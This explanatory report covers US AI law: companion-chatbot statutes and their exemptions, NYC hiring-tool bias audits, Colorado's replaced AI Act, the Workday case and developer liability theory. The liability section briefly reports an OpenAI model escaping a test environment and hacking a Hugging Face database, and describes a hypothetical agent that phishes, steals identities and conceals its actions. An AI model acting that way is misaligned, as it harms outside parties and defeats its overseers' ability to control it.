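State laws would differ in how they treat a fantasy video game character that remembers the player, asks about the player's feelings and will discuss subjects outside the game, such as a breakup. California exempts game characters that can reply only about the game and "cannot" discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, so this character would not qualify. A blacksmith who talks only about swords would, provided that players couldn't get the underlying language model to discuss other subjects. New York has no exemption for games and would probably cover the first character because it asks unprompted questions. Nebraska would exempt that character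 as a feature of the game, whatever it discussed.

The last product is a stuffed bear with a microphone and a speaker. It remembers a child's earlier conversations and asks whether the child feels lonely. California exempts a stand-alone voice device only if it does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses, so the bear does not qualify. The bear would probably also meet New York's definition, which has no exemption for devices. Nebraska exempts software that works as a voice interface or voice-activated assistant for a consumer electronic device, with no condition about relationships. A lawyer could argue that a toy bear is not an "assistant", but the manufacturer would have a good chance of qualifying for the exemption.

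| Product | California | New York | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered ("capable") | Probably not covered ("unprompted") | Covered as a separate app, exempt inside another app ("feature") |
| Open-ended game character | Covered ("cannot") | Probably covered ("unprompted") | Exempt ("feature") |
| Talking bear that remembers the child | Covered ("relationship") | Probably covered ("unprompted") | Probably exempt ("device") |

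Oregon and Washington both exempt stand-alone voice devices, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that Washington limits the exemption to devices that do not sustain a relationship. The toy bear might therefore be regulated in Washington and exempt in Oregon. Washington's definition also omits the phrase about social needs, which removes one argument that the maker of a general assistant could use in California.

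According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association called the state's definition too broad and recommended New York's. But the year before, the head of another industry group, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, had argued that a separate California bill, AB 1064, described AI companions far too broadly, Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) groups that bill's definition with New York's. Opponents of AB 1064 also feared it would lead to many lawsuits, so how broad a definition companies will accept may depend on the penalties attached to it.

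### Google and the exemptions

McQue reported that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws. Public records from early 2026 show some of what the company wanted and why.

Google supported Hawaii's bill, SB 3001, but asked legislators to remove wording that extended it to AI systems integrated into other platforms or applications. It also asked them to exclude people who use a chatbot without an account from the bill's coverage, delete a provision that Google said let individuals sue, and require reminders every three hours instead of every hour. Google's written testimony is in the same legislative file as *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

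Google Maps uses generative AI to help people find places, and Google's chatbot, Gemini, can summarize a document in Google Docs. Google said the bill wouldn't appropriately cover such systems. It also argued that operators could meet the requirements only for logged-in users, and that reminders every three hours would match the rules in California and New York.

An exemption for any feature inside another app would depend on where the chatbot is rather than what it does. Google has a point about Maps, since few parents worry about their child becoming attached to a tool for finding restaurants. But Transformer reported that such an exemption could also cover popular chatbots from companies such as Meta and Google.

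Transformer found similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, and all six limited victims' ability to sue. Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said lobbyists were giving legislators complete bills. Bagchi had not seen a model bill, but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in shaping the bills.

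The exemption became law in Nebraska. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists a Google representative among those who spoke for the chatbot bill in February and lists no opponents. Legislators then passed the chatbot rules as part of LB 525, which also covers the privacy of farm data. The final text exempts features within other apps and bars private lawsuits. Both provisions match what Google sought in Hawaii, but neither the committee statement nor the final text identifies who drafted the wording.

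As introduced in February, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) contained nearly the same exemptions as Nebraska's. In May a Senate committee adopted narrower exemptions. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), a feature inside another app would be exempt only if its maker had not designed it to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. Features of social media platforms would get no exemption. This wording would exempt Google Maps but not a companion chatbot inside a social network, which suggests that legislators can answer Google's objection with a more careful definition.

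The industry was divided over Hawaii's bill. NetChoice (2026), a trade group, opposed it as too burdensome, particularly for smaller firms. Aidgentic, a company that helps small businesses adopt AI, objected that operators would be liable for faults in models they had not built and could not fix. Nebraska's law divides responsibility in the way Aidgentic feared, by shielding a model's developer when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. If only the developer can correct a fault, penalizing the operator may do little to prevent it.

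Hawaii's Department of the Attorney General warned that rules against statements that "simulate emotional dependence" or "romantic or sexual innuendos" might be too vague and might restrict protected speech. It recommended removing them, though the law Nebraska enacted includes both phrases.

### When a law moves effort from one harm to another

Even a well-drafted definition omits some harms, and a company may respond by neglecting them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper about pay. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks and pays for results on one of those, the worker does more of it. The worker also does less of the rest when the tasks compete for the same time and attention. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Sometimes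 the employer does better to pay a fixed wage.

Here the legislature is in the position of the employer, and the chatbot company is in the position of the worker. Suppose a company has ten safety engineers. Five work on incidents that a new law will penalize, such as sexual messages to children, and five work on incidents the law won't cover, such as chatbots reinforcing adults' delusions. Each engineer can prevent either 4 covered incidents or 5 uncovered ones a year, so the team prevents 20 covered and 25 uncovered incidents a year.

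After the law passes, the company assigns all ten engineers to preventing the incidents it covers. They now prevent 40 covered incidents and no uncovered ones. Covered incidents fall by 20, so a legislator who counted only those would call the law a success, but uncovered incidents rise by 25 and the total rises by 5.

The result depends on where the extra effort comes from. Let k be the number of engineers who leave uncovered work for each one added to covered work. Each addition then changes the number of incidents averted by

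4 − 5k.

If every added engineer comes from the other half of the team, k is 1 and each move adds one incident overall. The law reduces total incidents only if k is below 0.8. If the company hires two new engineers and moves only three, k is 0.6. Covered incidents still fall by 20, but uncovered ones rise by only 15. An expression of the same form appears in Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward when the employer can measure only one of two tasks.

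Enlarging the team could avoid the problem. The example also assumes that all incidents are equally bad. If a covered incident does more than 1.25 times as much harm as an uncovered one, the law reduces harm even if the team stays the same size. Legislators could reasonably judge a child's suicide to be that much worse than most other harms a chatbot might cause.

Some safety work reduces both the harms a law covers and those it doesn't. A system that detects suicidal users might also detect delusional ones, and a company that learns to estimate age can use that knowledge for protections no statute requires. In the 1991 model, such tasks are complements, so rewarding one increases effort on the other. A company also has less reason to move engineers away from work on uncovered harms if it has to pay damages for those harms or loses customers over them.

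Chatbot laws could lead companies to substitute between products as well as between tasks. If a statute exempts features inside other apps, a company might move its companion chatbot into a game or a social network instead of making it safer. The move would require no extra safety staff, and any harm the chatbot caused there would no longer be counted as a covered incident.

### Measured effects so far

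No published study appears to measure whether these laws reduce harm, or whether companies have moved effort away from harms the laws don't cover. Most of the laws have not taken effect yet. California doesn't require operators to send their first annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027.

Those reports will contain little information about harm. Operators must describe their protocols and state how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had more users, that its software had become better at recognizing distress, or that the software now showed a hotline number to anyone who mentioned being sad. Washington operators will have to publish a similar count.

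The different starting dates may give researchers a better test. They could compare self-harm among teenagers in states whose laws begin in January 2027 with states that have no such law, though deaths are rare enough that a real effect might be hard to detect. The comparison would fail if companies made the same changes nationwide, and they may well do so to avoid running 12 versions of one chatbot. To check for substitution, researchers would also need to track harms outside the statutes, which the reports required by California and Washington need not cover.

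## Laws against biased automated decisions

The United States banned hiring discrimination by race and sex long before employers began using software to screen applicants. American law recognizes both disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group without adequate justification. A hiring tool that never sees an applicant's race can still have a disparate impact, for example by favoring certain postcodes in a segregated city. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, as Herbosch (2026) explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*.

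Lawmakers and plaintiffs have tried three ways to address bias in automated decisions. New York City makes employers publish statistics about their hiring tools. Colorado passed a law imposing a general duty to take care against bias, then repealed it before it took effect. Job applicants are suing a software company in federal court in California under ordinary discrimination law.

### New York City's bias audits

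New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. It covers software based on machine learning or similar techniques that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment in hiring and promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

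The audit reports an impact ratio for each group. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is

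0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or set any other minimum ratio. If the tool advanced 50 men and 10 women, the employer could publish the ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law. But anyone suing the employer for discrimination could use the published figure, so an employer with bad results has a reason not to publish them.

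The ratio can also mislead when data are missing. If the tool rejected another 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120 and the true ratio 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that many tools could violate the four-fifths rule.

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the shares are equal and the ratio is 1. An employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers might still interview nine men and one woman, and the audit would not show this.

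Audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity but need not cover other characteristics, such as age and disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research which found that industry lobbying helped shape this omission and the definition of a covered tool.

### Few audits and little enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found that 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

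The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools do not "substantially assist" a decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer complied.

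A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits. By early November 2024 they had located 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report estimated that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

The published results look good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But the published audits can't show whether most of the tools treat groups similarly or employers with worse results kept them private.

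City inspectors could have investigated, but they did little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department in charge had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, yet 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants who don't know that software screened them also have little reason to call. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

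New York's record is weak evidence against audits in general because the city barely enforced its audit requirement. Better enforcement would deal with sloppy reports, but it would do less about employers who can avoid the law by describing a score as one factor among several.

### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have made that description less useful. It applied to AI that made important decisions about people or was a "substantial factor" in them. Like the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, it covered several fields, including employment, education, lending, housing and health care. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.2 could not have just published it, because reasonable care would presumably have required an investigation.

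No company ever had to comply with the Act. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that in August 2025 legislators postponed the compliance date from February to June 30, 2026, after businesses complained of the burden. Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had asked for changes. In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing mainly that the Act violated the First Amendment, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, claiming that the Act also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Weiser agreed to delay enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that on April 27 a federal court also issued a temporary order blocking enforcement.

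On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's pending lawsuit could delay it.

| Subject | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Dropped; existing discrimination law applies |
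| Risk-management programs | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Required every year | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Developers' documentation | Required, partly public | Required, but only for deployers |
| Notice that a company uses the technology | Required | Required |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
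| Small deployers | Had a carve-out | No carve-out |

Under the new law, an employer that rejects an applicant with the help of a covered system must explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant can then ask for the system's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. Applicants can correct factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply default to the system's output.

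Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties reach $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix the problem first. For the budget year in which the law takes effect, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. Given New York's experience, that looks like too little for a law covering seven sectors.

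### How Colorado assigns fault

SB 26-189 relies on the state's existing laws to prohibit discrimination and adds rules on who is liable for it. Both the developer and the deployer can be liable when a covered system materially influences a discriminatory decision, and a court divides responsibility according to their relative fault.

If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer 60 percent at fault and the employer 40 percent, the developer owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The law creates no new right to collect the full amount from either one, so if the developer goes bankrupt, the applicant might lose most of the award unless another law allows them to collect the developer's share from the employer.

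The developer is liable under these provisions only if the employer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed, documented or contracted for. If an employer bought a scheduling tool and used it to choose whom to hire, the developer would have a strong defense. The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor can't use its standard contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to its customers.

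Illinois has also built on its general discrimination law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice. These states are relying on discrimination law to handle cases where software contributed to the decision, and the main test of this approach is still under way.

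### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, rejected applicants allege that the software's AI features discriminate by age, race, sex and disability when they score, sort and screen people. The court refused to dismiss the case early on because it found it plausible that the tools were involved in hiring decisions and created discriminatory disparities, according to Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

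On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave its recommendations. By contrast, whether Local Law 144 applies depends on that weight.

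Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected that argument, though HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had accepted it in other cases. In June 2026 she also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse the age ruling later.

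More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company argues that employers choose which features to turn on, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. More than three years after the case began, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

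Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail wherever people send them, so this comparison doesn't show whether the tools changed anyone's chances.

Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. This argument may be harder to answer, since nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants without ages. A New York audit would not have supplied that ratio either, because those audits don't cover age.

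The case matters more because, in April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, but they have to find the evidence and pay for experts themselves.

### The argument over Colorado's repeal

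The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, criticized the repeal in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It objected that SB 26-189 removes important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decisions, and gives individuals no right to sue over violations. The last point is correct for the notices and human reviews, but the new law preserves existing rights to sue for discrimination.

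Defenders of the new law say the original Act would have cost too much. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation, in which many technology companies warned that the 2024 Act would drive firms away from Colorado. The new law had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. It is also not especially weak by American standards. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, while California's comparable privacy rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making.

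Neither side can show what effect the 2024 Act would have had, because it never applied to anyone. Companies might have left the state, or written their impact assessments and carried on as before.

Herbosch makes a more general argument for something like the new law. He argues that sweeping mandates such as the EU's AI Act and a ban on state AI regulation both fail to solve the practical problems that AI creates for discrimination and liability law. One problem is that the company holds information the injured person lacks. A developer or deployer may not even have kept the records needed to prove fault. Herbosch therefore recommends adding narrow procedural duties, such as good documentation and clear accountability, to existing law. He expects these to provide most of the protection with little harm to innovation.

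SB 26-189 fits much of that description. Developers must document their systems, and both developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. But the law doesn't expressly require employers to record how often a system rejects people from different groups, which is the evidence a disparate-impact claim depends on. A rejected applicant in Colorado will learn which system an employer used, but not whether it rejects older people more often. The repealed impact assessments might have produced that evidence. A narrower requirement to record selection rates, including rates by age, would fill much of the gap without bringing back the whole Act.

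### When a manager uses a chatbot to rank applicants

All three approaches developed around decision-making software that companies sell. A general-purpose model can do the same work without anyone buying a hiring tool. For example, a manager could paste 40 résumés into an ordinary chatbot, ask it to rank them, and interview the top five.

New York's law would probably cover the ranking if the manager never read 35 of the 40 résumés, because the employer would have relied on the output alone. The employer would have needed an independent audit first, which it could hardly have arranged without knowing what the manager was doing. If the manager read all 40 and treated the ranking as a second opinion, the law would probably not apply.

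Colorado's 2024 Act might have covered both cases, depending on whether the ranking was a "substantial factor". Its duty of reasonable care could have given employers a reason to anticipate informal use, for example by setting rules on what staff may do with chatbots.

The replacement is harder to apply. It excludes tools that people use solely to summarize or organize information for human review, so asking the chatbot for summaries would probably be exempt, but asking it for a ranking would not. Another exclusion covers technology that answers questions in ordinary language, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. The employer could point to the chatbot's terms of use, and the attorney general could reply that the manager plainly intended to use it for such a decision. The words "intended by a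 person" allow both readings, and the attorney general can write clarifying rules.

The chatbot's developer would be in a stronger position than the employer. If its terms prohibited using the chatbot for hiring decisions and it had never marketed the chatbot for that purpose, the fault provisions would generally not make it liable. It could also argue more convincingly than Workday that it took no part in hiring, because its chatbot is a general tool, while Workday's tools exist to help employers assess applicants.

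Existing discrimination law reaches the employer most directly, since it applies whether the manager used a chatbot, a spreadsheet or instinct. But bias is hard to prove, because an applicant may never learn about the chatbot and one ranking provides too little data to show a pattern. If the 40 applicants were 20 men and 20 women, and the chatbot chose three men and two women, the women's impact ratio would be 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. If it had chosen two men and three women, the men would have fallen below the threshold instead. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* can at least look for a pattern across hundreds of employers using the same product. When thousands of managers each write their own prompt, the bias could be just as widespread, but no single employer or developer may hold the data needed to detect it.

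## Liability: making developers pay for harm

Liability law doesn't need a legislature to define a companion chatbot or list the characteristics a bias audit must cover. Its incentive for safety depends on how likely a company is to pay for the harm it causes, and how much.

### How damages change a safety decision

Suppose a chatbot company has a 10 percent chance of causing $40 million of harm, and a $2 million precaution would cut that chance to 2 percent. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the precaution would lower its expected damages from $4 million to $0.8 million. That saves $3.2 million, so even a company that cared only about money would spend the $2 million.

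In practice many victims recover nothing, because they can't afford a lawyer or never learn that an AI system was involved. If victims recover only a third of the $40 million, the company pays about $13.3 million, and the precaution saves it

(0.10 − 0.02) × $13.3 million = $1.07 million.

The company now does better by skipping the precaution, even though taking it would still prevent $3.2 million of expected harm. With these numbers, the company will take the precaution only if victims recover at least 62.5 percent of their losses.

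Courts could restore the incentive by tripling damages for the victims who do recover them, which brings the saving back to $3.2 million. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) defends extra damages for this reason, but ordinarily only where the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If every victim recovered damages and courts still tripled them, the precaution would save the company $9.6 million, so it might spend $9 million to prevent $3.2 million of harm.

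Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it might cause, and extra damages don't deter such a company. A company with only $10 million to lose would save 8 percent of that, or $0.8 million, by taking the precaution. That is less than the precaution costs, so the company would skip it. Tripling the award wouldn't change that decision, because a third of the harm would be enough to bankrupt the company. It would need $25 million in assets before the precaution was worth buying.

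All these cases follow from one condition. Let C be the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ the chance of harm without and with it, and H the size of the harm. Let q be the share of the harm for which victims recover, m the number by which courts multiply damages, and A the most the company can pay. A company that cares only about money takes the precaution if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × the smaller of qmH and A.

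### When liability works better than regulation

A legislature could instead simply require the $2 million precaution. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide which approach is better:

- Who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the danger better than the government does.
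- Whether the company could pay for the harm. If it couldn't, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
- Whether the company would face a lawsuit. Liability works badly when victims can't tell who harmed them, or that anyone did.
- What each approach costs to run. Lawsuits cost money mainly when something has gone wrong, while a regulator also has to supervise companies that would never have harmed anyone.

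In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, and that neither is necessarily better than the other. Regulators make mistakes because they lack perfect information, and liability falls short because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay.

AI harms differ a lot on these points. When a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the family has a reason to sue, there may be a record of every message, and a large company can pay the damages. A job applicant who never learns that a chatbot ranked the applicants' résumés will not sue. The victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid might well sue, but their losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

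In *The case for AI liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that a strong reason to prefer liability is that regulators have to settle in advance how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree profoundly about that. Liability doesn't require them to agree, because damages depend on the injuries that occur. Weil adds that companies have little reason to do more than a rule requires, and limited reason to keep improving safety after official approval. But a company that expects to pay for injuries has to keep looking for cheap ways to prevent them. This argument depends on companies wanting to find out about their risks, and liability can also discourage them from finding out.

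### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Most people who sue an AI developer in the United States will have to prove negligence. Under strict liability they would only have to prove that the developer caused the harm.

In the example above, a company with enough money takes the precaution under either rule, because skipping it costs an expected $4 million. Under strict liability, the company pays $2 million for the precaution and expects to pay $0.8 million in damages from the remaining risk, a total of $2.8 million. Under negligence, it pays only the $2 million, provided the court agrees that the precaution was reasonable care.

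The rules lead to different choices when the court doesn't consider every decision that affected the risk. Weil gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built a system that nobody fully knows how to make safe. Weil's earlier essay *Your AI Breaks It?* therefore compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which the law treats as "abnormally dangerous" activities. People who do these things must pay for the resulting injuries however careful they were.

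Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence and thinks Weil describes it too narrowly. Courts sometimes find that a company should not have sold a product at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This evidence is limited because the early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots that encouraged suicide or delusions, which developers could foresee. Weil's argument is about behavior that current science can't predict, which courts have hardly begun to consider.

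Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers don't collect all the benefits of what they build. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $5 million to users and earn the developer $500,000, but a few people use them to harm themselves, at a cost of $1 million. If the developer had to pay for every injury, it would lose $500,000 by answering and would probably make the chatbot refuse. Refusing would avoid $1 million in harm but deprive users of answers worth $5 million. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if answering was unreasonable or if it had left out a sensible safeguard, such as monitoring for signs of distress.

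Weil would use subsidies to address these unpaid benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer could accept a general subsidy and still block the medical questions. The government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing that well. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger than Weil's here, at least for general-purpose chatbots. It is weaker for a capability such as designing new pathogens, where the danger to outsiders is much larger. Weil's dynamite comparison fits that case better, though Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line between abnormally dangerous capabilities and merely useful ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders.

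Without new legislation, courts may decide whether AI makers face strict liability. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that judges are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

Product liability combines elements of both rules. It holds makers responsible for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and Ramakrishnan points out that some of its tests are close to negligence while others are stricter. It could help victims who often can't recover damages under negligence law. Under existing negligence law, a developer usually owes no duty of care to a child who suffers severe distress but no physical injury from a chatbot's sexualized conversations, or to a customer defrauded by a sales chatbot. Both victims might recover damages if a court treated the chatbot as a defective product.

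But product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something. It would not cover a developer whose poor security let a criminal steal a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan argues that it also does not cover a developer's internal use of a model, whereas negligence does. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios.

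Weil and Ramakrishnan each propose a way to help victims when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person. In Weil's example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides what it has done. Under existing law, the victims would need to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable for conduct that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended it or could have foreseen it. For wrongs that depend on intent, such as fraud, the court would presume that the agent had the intent a person acting that way would have had.

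Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction doctrine" would keep negligence but let a jury infer it from the model's behavior alone. The victims of the phishing agent would not need an expert to explain what went wrong inside the model, but the developer could still try to show that it had been careful. This version gives developers more reason to take precautions they can later prove, but it makes victims less certain that they will be compensated.

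### The chatbot lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, was an early case applying these rules to a chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims of Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, and held that the chatbot was a product under product liability law. The ruling came from a trial court at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other courts. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

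In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. As a result, no jury will decide whether the chatbot was defective or caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. They claim that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day. According to the complaint, this cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Adam already suffered from mental illness.

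If the case is decided on negligence, the allegations about the launch matter a great deal, because they concern how carefully OpenAI behaved. Under pure strict liability, the family would have less need to investigate them. Ramakrishnan sees the need to investigate as an advantage of negligence, since lawsuits about fault can expose corporate decisions and damage reputations. But plaintiffs would probably look for such evidence under any rule, because proof of recklessness can bring punitive damages.

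Both companies changed their products while families were suing them. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines filed their complaint. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Neither company had lost at trial, so the threat of damages may have influenced them, but they were under other pressure too. In October 2025 senators introduced the GUARD Act and California's governor signed SB 243.

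By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, as Axios reported.

### Writing liability into statute

Legislators who want more certainty than the courts have provided can write the rules themselves, but then they have to decide which systems the rules cover.

The Center for Humane Technology's liability framework applies only to "inherently dangerous" AI, although the Center called the framework "future-proof". It covers the most capable general models, using a definition from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It also covers systems for a list of uses, including critical infrastructure, vehicles, medical devices, influencing voters, collecting biometric data without consent, and making important decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

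Companionship is not on the list, so a companion chatbot that ran on a small model might fall outside the framework, even if it harmed a child in the way that prompted the lawsuits against Character.AI. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so a law that referred to its definition might already have needed amending. The framework's duty of care could adapt to new dangers, but only in the systems it covers.

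For covered systems, the framework's test is whether the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of a safer design and any loss of usefulness. This is close to the comparison in the $2 million example. Developers would also have to update or recall a product to address dangers they should have discovered after its release. A company that tested its system to federal standards, reduced the risks it found and published an "AI Data Sheet" would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the claimant could try to rebut this.

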